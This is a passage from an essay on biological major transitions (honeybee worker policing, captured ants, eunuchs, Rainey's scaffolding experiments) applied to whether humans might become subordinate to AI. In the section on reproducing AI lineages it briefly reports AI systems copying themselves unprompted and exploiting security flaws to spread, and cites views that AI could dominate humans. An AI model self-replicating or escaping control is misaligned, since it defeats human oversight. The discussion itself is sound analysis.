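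Humans may be hardest to replace in roles where being human is part of the role. Someone who wants to ride a horse will not be satisfied with a motorcycle, and someone who wants a human friend or teacher may not accept a machine. A good enough imitation could weaken this preference, as an artificial horse might weaken the rider's. The law can reserve voting and jury service for humans no matter how well a machine could do them, and people would keep those roles for as long as they could keep such laws in force.

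## Sterile workers: why bees and ants serve a queen

Honeybees and most ants depend on sterile workers. Unlike a sheep, which serves another species, a worker bee usually serves her own mother, and biologists long explained her service mainly by kinship. Later research showed that workers also force one another to stay sterile. Force might tie people to an AI system, although kinship could not.

### How a larva becomes a worker

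A honeybee colony has one queen, tens of thousands of workers and, for part of the year, some males. The queen mates with 10 to 20 males early in life, stores their sperm and lays nearly all the eggs. Fertilised eggs produce females, and unfertilised eggs produce males. Workers are female and cannot mate, but they have ovaries, so they can lay unfertilised eggs and have sons.

Any fertilised egg can become a queen or a worker, as Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019) explain in *Revising the Superorganism*. Which one a larva becomes depends on the cell it grows in and the food it gets, both of which workers provide. They build a large cell for a future queen and feed her royal jelly from their glands. The jelly speeds up her growth and alters chemical marks on her DNA that affect which genes are active. Other larvae grow in small cells on a mixture of jelly, honey and pollen, and become workers.

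The queen does not make this choice. In the common wasp, a change in the queen's chemical signals prompts workers to build the large cells, and they stop building comb if she dies, but honeybee workers still build queen cells after their queen has died. Canciani and colleagues conclude that the honeybee colony as a whole regulates how its members develop, through signals passed among the queen, workers and young.

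The same signals affect what adult workers do. A worker usually nurses larvae until she is about 11 days old, does other jobs in the nest until about 18 days, and then collects food outside. When a swarm leaves to found a new nest, it soon runs short of young bees, and some old foragers go back to nursing.

A female larva would often get more copies of her genes into the next generation as a queen than as a worker. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate that about 56% of female honeybee larvae should become queens if they could choose, but only about one in 10,000 does. Workers have less control in the stingless bees called *Melipona*. Their queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical closed cells, so workers cannot hold a larva back by underfeeding her. Up to 20% of the females become queens, which is the share the calculation predicts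 for a species whose queens mate once. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense:

rb > c

Here b is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and c is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Relatedness, r, is the probability, above the population average, that the helper and the relative share a gene by descent. The rule works because a gene can spread through copies in relatives as well as through its carrier's own young.

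Suppose a bird could raise two chicks of her own but instead helps her full sister, with whom her relatedness is 0.5. If the help lets the sister raise five extra chicks, then 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2, and selection favours helping. If it adds only three chicks, the product is 1.5, and selection favours raising her own. For a half-sister, with a relatedness of 0.25, even five extra chicks would be too few.

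Bees have unusual family relationships because males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, which they pass whole to every daughter. Two workers with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from the queen, which makes their relatedness 0.75. Workers with different fathers have a relatedness of only 0.25.

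### Why workers gain by stopping one another

Since workers can have only sons, they compete with the queen and with one another over who produces the colony's males. A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he carries a copy of any given gene of hers. It is 0.5 for her own son and 0.25 for her brother, the queen's son. Her brother's figure is lower because only half of her genes came from the queen, and he has an even chance of inheriting each of those.

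Her relatedness to a sister's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If k males contributed equally, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k, so the average relatedness between workers is

(1/k) × 0.75 + (1 − 1/k) × 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.5/k

A sister passes half of her genes to her son, which halves the figure:

0.125 + 0.25/k

| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Sister's son | Brother |
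|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.25 |

A worker who destroys a sister's egg loses a nephew but gains a brother if the colony raises one of the queen's sons instead. This exchange favours the worker's genes when the queen has mated with more than two males. With ten mates, replacing 100 nephews with 100 brothers would raise the expected number of copies of a given gene from 15 to 25.

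Each worker would do best by having sons while preventing the other workers from having any. When every worker tries to stop the others, almost none of them has sons.

### The egg-removal experiment

Francis Ratnieks set out this prediction, known as worker policing, in 1988. The next year Ratnieks and Visscher reported a test of it in honeybees. They took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They placed both kinds in neighbouring cells of the size used for raising males, then put the comb into another hive, behind a barrier that kept out that hive's queen. All 15 test colonies discriminated against the worker-laid eggs, and many of those eggs were gone within an hour, as Ratnieks recounts in *Male Production*.

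In such experiments, workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones, which would make policing very wasteful. Moving the eggs may have caused some of these losses. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) reports that, among queen-laid eggs that nobody had handled, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of those in male cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells over two days, and the queen soon replaced most of them.

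Honeybee workers keep laying eggs despite policing, so a colony is in constant conflict over reproduction even though it looks harmonious. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used genetic markers to identify the mothers of 1,950 male eggs. From the eggs that remained after 2 and 16 hours, and the speed at which workers removed them, he estimated that workers had laid about 7% of the male eggs. At the rate he measured, workers removed about half of the remaining worker-laid eggs every 27 minutes. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

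### How far enforcement explains sterility

One way to measure the effect of policing is to work out what workers would do without it. A worker who starts laying gains some sons, but she stops working, so the colony raises fewer young. As more workers lay, each one's gain shrinks and the cost to the colony grows. Ratnieks and Wenseleers show that in a large colony the two balance when the share of workers that lay is

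(1 − R) / (1 + R)

where R is the average relatedness among workers. With one mate R is 0.75 and the share is 14%. With ten mates R is 0.3 and the share is 54%.

In honeybee colonies with a queen, only 0.01–0.1% of workers lay eggs. Kinship alone would keep a little under half of workers from laying, so something else must restrain nearly all the rest. In colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, about 40% of workers lay, which is fairly close to the little over half expected from kinship alone. This is an imperfect test, because a colony without a queen will soon die out and its workers no longer receive her chemical signals.

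Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed a larger share of workers' eggs. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species where they were more closely related, the opposite of what would be expected if kinship were the main restraint. The effect of kinship was easiest to see in colonies without a queen, where policing had stopped and more closely related workers held back more, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

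The same two biologists compared 109 species of ants, bees and wasps in 2006. Among the species with behavioural data, workers policed in all seven where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the 34 others. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in 15 species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, compared with 14% in 75 species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

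Relatedness is one reason to police. Another is that laying workers do less work, so stopping them can make a colony more productive. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) favours the productivity explanation. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply that their larger comparison does show an effect of relatedness, though they accept that much of the variation remains unexplained.

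In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) show that effective policing can remove any incentive for workers to reproduce selfishly. If nestmates destroy nearly every egg a worker lays, she does better to help the queen, and selection favours workers that never try to lay. Policing can eventually become hard to see, and an observer might think the workers serve willingly even though their service evolved under coercion.

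Some females still evade the limits on reproduction. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, females in worker-sized cells sometimes develop into dwarf queens. Dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens that colonies raise but only 22% of those that head a colony. Workers of some Asian honeybees lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, their mother.

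The first worker castes probably evolved without coercion. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, argue that permanent castes evolved only where both parents were strictly monogamous. A female in such a family has a relatedness of 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. The average is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring, so selection could favour staying to help even if helping was only slightly more efficient than breeding alone. Once permanent castes had evolved, no lineage returned to solitary life. On this account, queens that mate with many males, as honeybee queens do, evolved only after workers had lost the ability to leave.

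### What remains without kinship

People share no genes by descent with an AI system, so r is zero and Hamilton's rule becomes 0 > c. That is false whenever helping reduces the number of offspring the helper has. A gene that led people to give up having children to serve AI would become rarer, however much the AI gained.

AI systems could be called culturally related to people, since they learn from human writing. Ideas can spread without their holders having children, as they have in monasteries for centuries, and AI systems could spread the idea that people should serve them. Unlike a worker bee, which cannot decide to become a queen, people can drop such an idea within a lifetime.

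Organisms can enforce cooperation without being related. Soybean plants, for example, cut off resources to root nodules whose bacteria fail to supply nitrogen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that coercion among unrelated partners often makes them treat each other more fairly, whereas in insect colonies it typically increases inequality. One reason is that unrelated partners can often end the relationship. People who could not refuse to deal with an AI system would lack that protection.

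Enforcement can also come from within the group. A queen cannot watch up to 50,000 workers, so they watch one another. People under AI might likewise face most of the pressure from other people, such as employers who dismiss anyone unwilling to follow an AI manager's instructions. The history of worker castes suggests that people might join an arrangement because it suited them and face coercion only after they could no longer leave.

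### Captured ants

Some ants serve a colony they are not related to. The North American ant *Protomognathus americanus* cannot find food or look after its young. Its workers raid the nests of smaller *Temnothorax* ants, kill or drive out the adults and carry off the brood. The stolen young grow up in the raiders' nest and work there. A typical nest has one queen, three to six raiders and about 30 captured workers, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *When ants stir up a rebellion*.

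The captured workers tend their captors' larvae as they would their own species' young, but many of those larvae never become adults. Achenbach and Foitzik (2009), in *First Evidence for Slave Rebellion*, found that captured workers killed two-thirds of their captors' female pupae. Later work found the same behaviour in populations from West Virginia, New York and Ohio, where an average of only 45% of the captors' offspring survived (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, *Slave rebellion is widespread in ants*, 2012). The review *Enslaved ants* notes that the reports come from laboratory studies, so the rate in wild nests could differ.

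The killing does not free the ants that do it, and they have no offspring to protect. Hamilton's rule suggests how the behavior could still evolve. A captured worker gives up almost nothing by killing a pupa, so c is close to zero. Fewer raiders will then grow up to attack nearby colonies, some of which contain her relatives, so even a small r is enough to satisfy the rule. The ants only have to react to something foreign about the pupae.

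This case fits people under AI better than the honeybee does, because the workers serve strangers and gain nothing for their relatives. Their captors exploit the workers' instinct to care for young, which evolved for a different purpose. If AI systems behaved enough like children or friends, they could similarly benefit from people's instincts to look after children and stay loyal to friends.

The captured ants also have some power, because their captors cannot raise young without them. People who keep AI running have similar power over it, and could use that power more deliberately by refusing to work or demanding changes. Such power lasts only while the workers are hard to replace, and the captors can replace lost ants by raiding again.

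### Why human societies are less unified than hives

In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) contrast sterile insect castes with humans, whom they call "a profoundly ambivalent social animal". Sterility removes most of the genetic competition among the workers in an insect colony, so selection can act mainly on the colony as a whole. People cooperate on a similar scale, but nearly all of them can have children, so what is best for an organisation often conflicts with what is best for its members.

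Honeybee workers lay thousands of eggs, which other workers then destroy. The idea that rebel workers cannot reproduce, on which part of the contrast is based, is therefore too simple.

 The larger point survives, because those workers very rarely raise a son, whereas human parents usually raise their own children.

Heylighen and Campbell compare how workers keep one another sterile with how people watch for and punish rule-breakers. Such policing works well in small groups, where everyone can see what everyone else does. Larger societies add religious and moral teaching, laws and markets, but each has weaknesses. Laws, for instance, are not enough on their own, because no society can afford a police officer for every citizen.

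AI could remove that limit, because a system that monitored everyone's messages, payments and movements might cost far less than a police force with the same reach. People would still want children and lives of their own, so they would be just as ambivalent, but they would have less room to act on it. Society could then look more like a hive from the outside, even though people's motives had not changed.

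### Eunuchs in early empires

Rulers have created sterile classes of people by force. Betzig (2014) argues in *Eusociality in history* that for more than 100,000 years people lived in small foraging groups in which most men and women could have children. After farming began, about 10,000 years ago, reproduction became much more unequal. Kings in Mesopotamia, Egypt, India and China, and later rulers in Greece and Rome, collected thousands of women, and thousands of eunuchs guarded and supported the children. The trend reversed only a few hundred years ago.

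*Diacamma* ants are a close insect parallel. The breeding female bites small structures off young females' bodies, which leaves them permanently sterile, and they become workers (OIST's *Robbed of Royalty*). If no breeding female is present, the young females keep these structures and can reproduce.

Eunuchs show that people can be forced into a sterile role within one generation, without kinship to the ruler or any genetic change. They do not show that humans were evolving into a species with castes. Eunuchs had no children to inherit the role, so rulers had to keep finding and castrating new boys and men, and the class disappeared when the institutions that did this collapsed. A honeybee colony, by contrast, produces new workers from every generation of eggs.

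The motive for keeping others from breeding may not apply to AI either. A king who kept other men from breeding could have more children himself. An AI system has no children to favour. It might still want fewer people if they competed with it for land or energy, or more people if it needed their labour.

### Could humans evolve into something like a hive?

Rainey considers what human groups would need to become evolutionary individuals, as bee colonies are. Human societies vary, and one can replace another, but they do not produce offspring societies that resemble them. Rainey compares this replacement to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain, which is competition between populations rather than reproduction by colonies.

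An authority could try to impose the missing conditions. It would assign people to groups, let them have children only within their group and forbid them to change groups. When a group reached a target, the authority would split it in two, and the new groups would replace ones that had failed. Selection would then act on groups. But their members would still be genetically diverse, and anyone who broke rules that put them at a disadvantage would gain by it. Rainey therefore thinks the arrangement would last only as long as someone outside the groups enforced it, and finds it hard to imagine who could keep doing so.

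This would change if only one lineage in each group reproduced, as a queen's does. Group members would then be close kin with fewer conflicts, and selection among groups could gradually turn people into parts of a larger whole. Rainey calls this "an infinitely remote possibility" and says the result would seem "truly horrific" to people alive now.

The argument is strong against such a change happening by itself. It is weaker if an AI system stayed in power for thousands of years, because the AI could be the lasting outside enforcer that Rainey finds hard to picture. Even then, the AI would need a reason to create human hives, and it could get most kinds of obedience much faster through surveillance, persuasion or control of people's incomes.

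Rainey's judgement also refers to present-day humans because the members of a human hive might be as content as domestic hens. Their contentment would not show that people today would be wrong to prevent such a hive.

### Ants and the size of human brains

Another comparison with ants concerns thinking rather than reproduction. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed the sizes of 985 fossil and modern human skulls and concluded that human brains had shrunk within about the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people needed less brain tissue once societies stored knowledge outside the head and made decisions in groups. They used ants as a model because ant colonies also divide labour, sometimes farm, and solve problems no single ant could.

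Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski, whose reanalysis found no clear evidence of shrinkage, objected in 2022 that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century and only 23 came from the period that mattered most for the claim. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. If such societies had caused brains to shrink, the shrinkage should have happened at different times too. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that human brains had shrunk, but that when and why were still open questions.

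Even a confirmed decline in human brain size would be weak evidence that people were becoming like worker ants. A worker has almost no offspring of her own, so selection can shrink her brain if that helps the colony raise more queens and males. For smaller brains to spread among humans, people who had them would need to leave more descendants or help their relatives do so. Smaller brains might spread because they save energy, but then they would have benefited the people who had them. Handing over more thinking to AI would shrink human brains through selection only if it also affected who had children.

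## Could humans and AI become one unit? Three proposed routes

Mitochondria and worker bees became parts of larger units because selection acted on cells and colonies that reproduced as wholes. These precedents fully apply only if a unit made up of humans and AI systems, or human–AI composite, could also vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. No such composite exists. Rainey gives the most detailed account of how one might arise.

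Any such account risks being circular. Biologists normally explain complicated traits, such as reproduction, by natural selection. But selection cannot act on groups as units until the groups reproduce, so it cannot explain how they began reproducing.

### How outside conditions can make a group reproduce

Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make a loose group reproduce as a unit before it can do so on its own. Rainey's example is a pond where single-celled organisms have used up most of the oxygen. Cells grow much better at the surface, but they need something to hold on to. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat around it. Eventually a mat becomes too heavy and sinks. A cell from a surviving mat then reaches the empty reed and starts a new mat that resembles the surviving one.

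The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, and when one mat sinks, a new one can take its place. Selection therefore acts on mats as well as cells. Cells that make more glue divide more slowly, so they may become rarer within a mat, but their mat lasts longer and colonises more reeds. Over many rounds, the mats may evolve their own way of reproducing, for example through specialised cells that disperse, and then they no longer need the reeds. Laboratory microbes have evolved life cycles of this kind.

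### The red-and-green experiment

The mats consist of relatives, but humans and AI are unlike partners. Rainey's 2023 paper also reports an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, identical except that one glows red and the other green. The researchers put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells. An even mixture looks yellow, and they defined success as a color close to yellow.

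Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 yellowest of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They founded two new communities from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each, which brought the total back to 60. In a control, they chose the 30 survivors at random. Both versions ran for 35 cycles.

Green cells grow faster than yellow ones, and they took over every community in the control. They could do so even with a small advantage. If green cells rose from 50% to 55% of a community in one cycle and kept the same advantage, they would reach 99.9% after 35 cycles. Communities in the selected lines stayed yellow, so selection among communities outweighed the green cells' faster growth within them.

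The communities had no reliable way to produce offspring like themselves. Even if both strains grew at the same rate, a random sample of 100 cells from an even mixture would contain between 45 and 55 red cells only about 73% of the time. A mutation that made the two strains regulate each other's growth could correct such errors, and communities with that mutation would spread. In models that Rainey cites, such regulation evolves and continues to work after the outside selection stops. The experiment shows only that communities respond while someone keeps selecting them.

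### A copied AI for every child

In Rainey's 2023 scheme for humans and AI, the law takes the place of the reeds. It would require everyone to have an AI device and ensure that each child received a new one with the contents of the parents' devices copied onto it. An AI device does not reproduce by itself, but the copying would give it descendants. Children would inherit their parents' genes along with algorithms shaped by their parents' years of use.

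Suppose half of all families have AI systems whose advice leads them to have 2.2 children on average, while the other families have 2.0. If every child keeps a copy of the family's system, the systems that lead to larger families will serve 52% of children in the next generation and about 72% after ten generations, even if nobody intends it.

Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data still on them. He thinks copying from only one parent would probably work best, because mitochondria from two parents can come into conflict. At first only the AI would depend completely on its partner, but he expects selection on human-AI pairs to make people completely dependent too. He also worries that governments or religious groups could tamper with what the devices pass on.

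A sceptic could object that the same argument applies to tools such as hammers, which people have long made, improved and taught their children to use without merging with them. Rainey replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, while AI learns from people and influences them in real time, so dependence could grow much faster. This explains why AI might become a closer partner than a hammer, but not why children would inherit it. If every child replaced the AI system with a new one, it would be no more heritable than a hammer.

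In a 2025 draft of his later paper, Rainey called the device example naive but kept it to illustrate the principle that a human-AI pair can evolve as a unit if parents reliably pass the AI part to their offspring.

### Three routes

Rainey's 2026 paper places this scheme alongside two other possibilities.

| Form of AI | Does the AI reproduce? | Do humans and AI reproduce as a unit? | Closest precedent |
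|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | No | No, except perhaps in a borderline case | Domesticated animals |
| Independent lineages | Yes | Only if they become tied to human lineages | Captive algae and bacteria |
| A part of human development | Yes, through copying from parents to children | Yes | Mitochondria |

### AI that lasts without reproducing

An AI system could organise human life for centuries without having offspring. Its developers would retrain and update it, and each version would keep what had worked. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during life, and thinks today's large language models broadly fit the description.

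Such a system could still affect human evolution if people who got on well with it had more children. Only the humans would evolve by natural selection, while the AI would be part of the scaffold, like the reeds in the pond.

This is closest to domestication, because the AI would shape people's lives without reproducing alongside them. Rainey's borderline case goes further, with institutions allowing people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. That would also meet Boudry and Friederich's stricter test for domestication, which requires control over reproduction.

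The sheep analogy fails because people would be retraining the AI that shaped them, and sheep have no such influence over farmers. Farmers also belong to a species with descendants to feed, while this kind of AI has no descendants.

### AI lineages that reproduce

AI systems might instead make copies of themselves that differ slightly and pass on those differences. Selection would then favour the versions that spread best. If people and some of these AI lineages did better together than apart, their interests could align. But independent lineages can evolve conflicting interests, so Rainey expects a stable partnership would need policing, sanctions or the freedom to choose partners.

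Captive algae and bacteria are the closest precedent, because their ancestors reproduced independently and one partner can gain while the other loses. But it's unclear from this comparison whether humans or AI would be the captive. *Chlorella* also live inside a *Paramecium* and pass to its daughter cells when it divides, whereas an AI system could copy itself onto thousands of computers without any of its users having a child.

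Researchers disagree about how close AI is to evolving in this way. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry maintains that AI is still fully domesticated. He argues that a gene's future depends on how well it performs, whereas whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

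In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but say that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For a lineage to evolve, differences between copies would also have to last over many rounds of copying, without people stopping the process. The evidence therefore weakens Boudry's reassurance about the future more than his description of the present. Boudry too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

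AI lineages that reproduced might never merge with people and might instead live as parasites on them, like the cancers that spread between dogs. Szathmáry expects that evolving AI could "replace or at least dominate humans", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where he studies evolution.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to describe a similar risk. Selection may favour AI that helps people, but too little to stop the human population from falling as AI becomes more abundant. In the model, AI reproduces more slowly when there are fewer people, which leaves it more vulnerable to shocks. When shocks reduce the amount of AI, it also does less harm to people. Each population affects the size of the other, as with foxes and rabbits, but they do not reproduce as a unit.

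### AI that children inherit

AI could also become part of how a child develops. Each child would grow up with an AI system that carried over information from the parents' systems, and children might eventually need such a system to develop normally. Rainey's draft calls this a "synthetic endosymbiosis" and suggests it could happen through brain implants, systems locked to a person's identity, or institutions that gave every child a system.

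Rainey contrasts this with a beaver's dam, which can outlast its builder but remains part of the surroundings. Language comes closer, since nearly every child learns it and societies cannot function without it. But a language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. The draft's nearest biological parallel is the peroxisome, a compartment in complex cells that has no DNA of its own. Cells build it from proteins encoded in the nucleus and pass it on when they divide.

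AI's origin is more like that of the peroxisome, since both arose within the lineage that uses them. What might follow is better compared to the mitochondrion, which has its own heritable information that can conflict with the nucleus. In this comparison the human lineage is the host that carries AI, the reverse of Rainey's warning that humans could end up like mitochondria. For humans to become the subordinate part, control would have to pass from the host to the AI it carries, and no such transfer happened in the cell.

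Another difference is that a company can update millions of AI systems overnight, whereas nothing can give every mitochondrion in a population the same new genome. If an update erased what each system had learned from its family, selection would have few inherited differences among the AI systems to act on.

Rainey thinks AI lineages and inherited AI could lead to the same result. A lineage that began independently could become so closely tied to people that parents passed it on to their children.

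### Companies that copy themselves

Businesses vary and compete, but they rarely produce new businesses that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm's AI contained its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules, the firm could copy the AI to another city, hire people there and create a close copy of itself. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most successfully. Firms would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

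In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt develops the idea for firms in which people and AI agents work as colleagues. The agents learn from the people, and copies of the agents take that knowledge to the next firm. A firm can copy itself only if it earns enough. If these firms outperformed firms staffed only by people, their members could become more specialised and more dependent on one another, which might start an unintended transition. Schönfeldt thinks political and religious organisations might evolve in the same way. The analysis is theoretical, and Schönfeldt describes its results as preliminary.

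In a hypothetical delivery company, ten branches each use slightly different AI scheduling rules. Every year the owner closes the five least profitable branches and opens five new ones that use copies of the survivors' AI. This is much like the bacterial experiment, with branches in place of wells. After 25 years, roughly one human generation, the rules have gone through 25 rounds of selection. They may be much stricter for drivers by then, although the drivers' genes have hardly changed.

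The closest precedent is the ant *Protomognathus americanus*, whose colonies reproduce but rely on workers captured from other nests. A firm's new branch would also recruit outsiders, whose children would have no part in the firm's reproduction. Unlike captured ants, employees can resign, at least if other employers offer something better.

The same comparison suggests that Schönfeldt's conclusion goes too far. Such a firm would fail Carmel and colleagues' test for a transition, because employees would still have children outside the firm. Its routines could evolve to make better use of people, but the people would be a resource it needed, not parts of a new individual.

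### McShea's four reasons for doubt

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares human societies with cells, bodies and insect colonies. He takes no firm position on whether societies have become individuals, and says his evidence is mostly impressionistic. His argument is about societies, so it needs some adjustment to apply to humans and AI.

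One reason for doubt is that human groups overlap. Selection can act on a group only if its members are more strongly connected to one another than to outsiders, but most people belong to a family, a workplace and several other groups at once. McShea compares this to chocolates melting together in a box. Units made of one person and one AI system could overlap too, because a person may use several AI systems and one model may serve millions of people.

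McShea also doubts that societies reproduce often enough to evolve complex adaptations. An entity can succeed by lasting, growing or reproducing, but complex adaptations come mainly from reproduction, because many offspring can test many variations at once. An aspen that spreads by cloning itself tests them much more slowly. Human societies mostly last or spread. AI infrastructure that never reproduced would have the same limitation, but firms that copied themselves every year would not.

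Human division of labour is also too easy to reverse for people to form one unit. People can change occupations, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. AI might push people into narrower jobs, but they could still retrain. Human societies also lack a small, permanent group of breeding members.

Finally, the parts of a larger individual usually lose some of their own internal structures, which McShea calls a "complexity drain". A skin cell has fewer of them than most free-living single-celled organisms, because the body feeds and moves it. People who rely on an app may lose the skill of navigating without it, but human anatomy has not lost structures in this way, and McShea thinks people are still physically capable of surviving alone in the wild.

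Rainey, citing McShea, agrees that an insect-like transition is improbable. He proposes instead that the unit would be a person and an inherited AI, rather than a whole society. This avoids much of the problem of reproduction, because people already have children. But it does not solve the problem of blurred edges, which gets worse if people can change their AI whenever they like.

### Slow generations and frequent switching

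People usually have children in their twenties or thirties, while AI companies replace their models within months. An AI system copied for a newborn would probably be obsolete before the child started school. AI that evolved independently could change even faster, since it could inherit acquired improvements and redesign itself instead of relying on useful mutations.

A transition can happen even when the parts multiply faster than the whole. The red and green bacteria divided many times between transfers, and mitochondria multiply throughout an animal's life. But selection on the larger unit has to be strong enough to control what happens inside it. The experimenters eliminated half the bacterial communities every two days. Selection through differences in how many children people have is much weaker and slower, so it would do little to counter the changes that companies make every few months.

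Switching products would weaken inheritance further. If a random 10% of people replaced their AI system each year, after 25 years only about 7% would still have the one they inherited. Rainey says people and the microbes that live in and on their bodies would evolve as units if babies got the microbes only from their mothers and no others arrived later. By that demanding standard, today's AI products are far from being inherited parts of people.

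Rainey's work suggests a partial reply to these objections, though he does not answer either directly. He says the rule for passing AI on matters more than the device. If people moved their data and settings to each new product, and later to their children's products, some inheritance could survive many upgrades. He also sees AI's fast learning as an advantage, because it lets people and AI adapt to each other quickly.

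This reply works only if enough of what the parents' AI learned reaches the children's AI and stays there. A law could require this by restricting which products people used, but someone would have to enforce it for many generations. Rainey doubts anyone could sustain such control over human breeding groups. He is more optimistic about AI because he expects dependence to eventually make the law unnecessary, but the law would have to last long enough for it to evolve.

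### Subordination without a new individual

A true human–AI composite therefore looks unlikely for at least several generations, but people could still be subordinate to AI, as sheep are to farmers. AI systems could decide who gets jobs and homes, and firms could keep only the people who follow their routines.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* similarly argues that people may become unable to live apart from a society even if that society never becomes able to reproduce. Shi notes that a navigation system can become indispensable while remaining an outside aid. He thinks people and AIs are now developing stable routines in which each continually responds to the other. Such a partnership could change a person's attention, memory and judgement without creating a shared mind or a new unit of selection. If the two relied on a lasting record of their interactions, an error in that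 record could affect the person's decisions for years.

Selection could turn people into specialised parts that served the reproduction of the whole only if humans and AI formed a composite. The composite would also give both partners a shared interest in reproducing. An AI system that controlled people without depending on their reproduction would lack that reason to keep them healthy, so people who never merged with AI could be as subordinate as mitochondria and less well protected. But their bodies and brains would not have evolved to need AI, so their descendants could relearn to live without it if they had the chance.

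## Why some transition theorists call subordination acceptable

Samuel Butler thought people would live well under machines because the machines would be kind to them. Some modern theorists also think humans could lose much of their independence without disaster, but they argue from what earlier transitions produced, how complex systems work, or a ruler's self-interest. These arguments have some force, but AI would weaken the ones that assume people will stay useful.

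### The appeal to earlier transitions

Rainey and Hochberg accept that a future in which humans cede control to systems they designed may look dystopian to people today, but they write that in evolutionary terms it may be "neither anomalous nor necessarily undesirable". Complex cells and many-celled bodies also arose through deep changes in autonomy and in the control of reproduction. These changes produced more stable, complex and integrated forms of life.

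With the word "necessarily", the claim is only that losing autonomy isn't always bad, which is true. People give up some autonomy when they join an orchestra or agree to drive on the same side of the road, and most are glad they did. These are better examples than the complex cell because the people involved can say whether they gained, and musicians can leave an orchestra if they are unhappy.

A whole can also become more stable while its parts do no better. A cell in the outer layer of human skin lasts only weeks, but the body may last eighty years, partly because it keeps replacing such cells. An AI-run society could likewise last a thousand years while treating the people in it as replaceable.

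Most of the earlier transitions probably harmed nobody, because genes, bacteria and single cells almost certainly cannot suffer, though insects might. Some of the organisms these transitions produced, such as dogs and humans, can feel a great deal. But in a union of humans and AI, the human parts could certainly suffer, while the whole might feel nothing. As Shi argues, a unit can evolve as an individual without thinking as one. If the union had no mind of its own, only the humans who had lost control to it could enjoy its complexity.

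The record of past transitions is also biased towards success. Suppose 1,000 pairs of microbes had begun to merge and only ten had left descendants. A biologist who studied only living organisms would see ten stable mergers and no failures, although the success rate was 1%. In reality, all known mitochondria seem to descend from a single merger, so the complex cell is one success from an unknown number of attempts.

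Organisms could also last without merging. SAR11, a group of free-living bacteria related to mitochondria, makes up about a quarter of the ocean's microbial plankton. Both the bacteria that became parts of complex cells and those that stayed independent have left a great many descendants.

Rainey and Hochberg suggest that competitive, economic or ecological pressures might select an AI system for its ability to integrate, persist and coordinate across human networks. A system could do all of this whether it made people's lives better or worse. Human welfare would improve only if improving it happened to help the system persist, or if people insisted on it.

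### Requisite variety

Heylighen predicts, more hopefully, that people will become freer as society integrates. In *The superorganism* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2000), he responds to the fear that a social superorganism would be a totalitarian state. He argues that specialisation gives people a wider choice of education and work, and that easier travel and communication let them move and speak more freely. In his view, integration mainly restrains the powerful, because organisations that depend on one another find it harder to dominate. He thinks the Soviet economy did badly because it lacked feedback. Its planners gave orders with little regard for the results and could not work out, for example, how many left shoes people needed.

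Heylighen also rejects the idea that a superorganism would resemble a hive in which everyone thinks alike. He bases this on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Roughly, the law is that a system can stay stable only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

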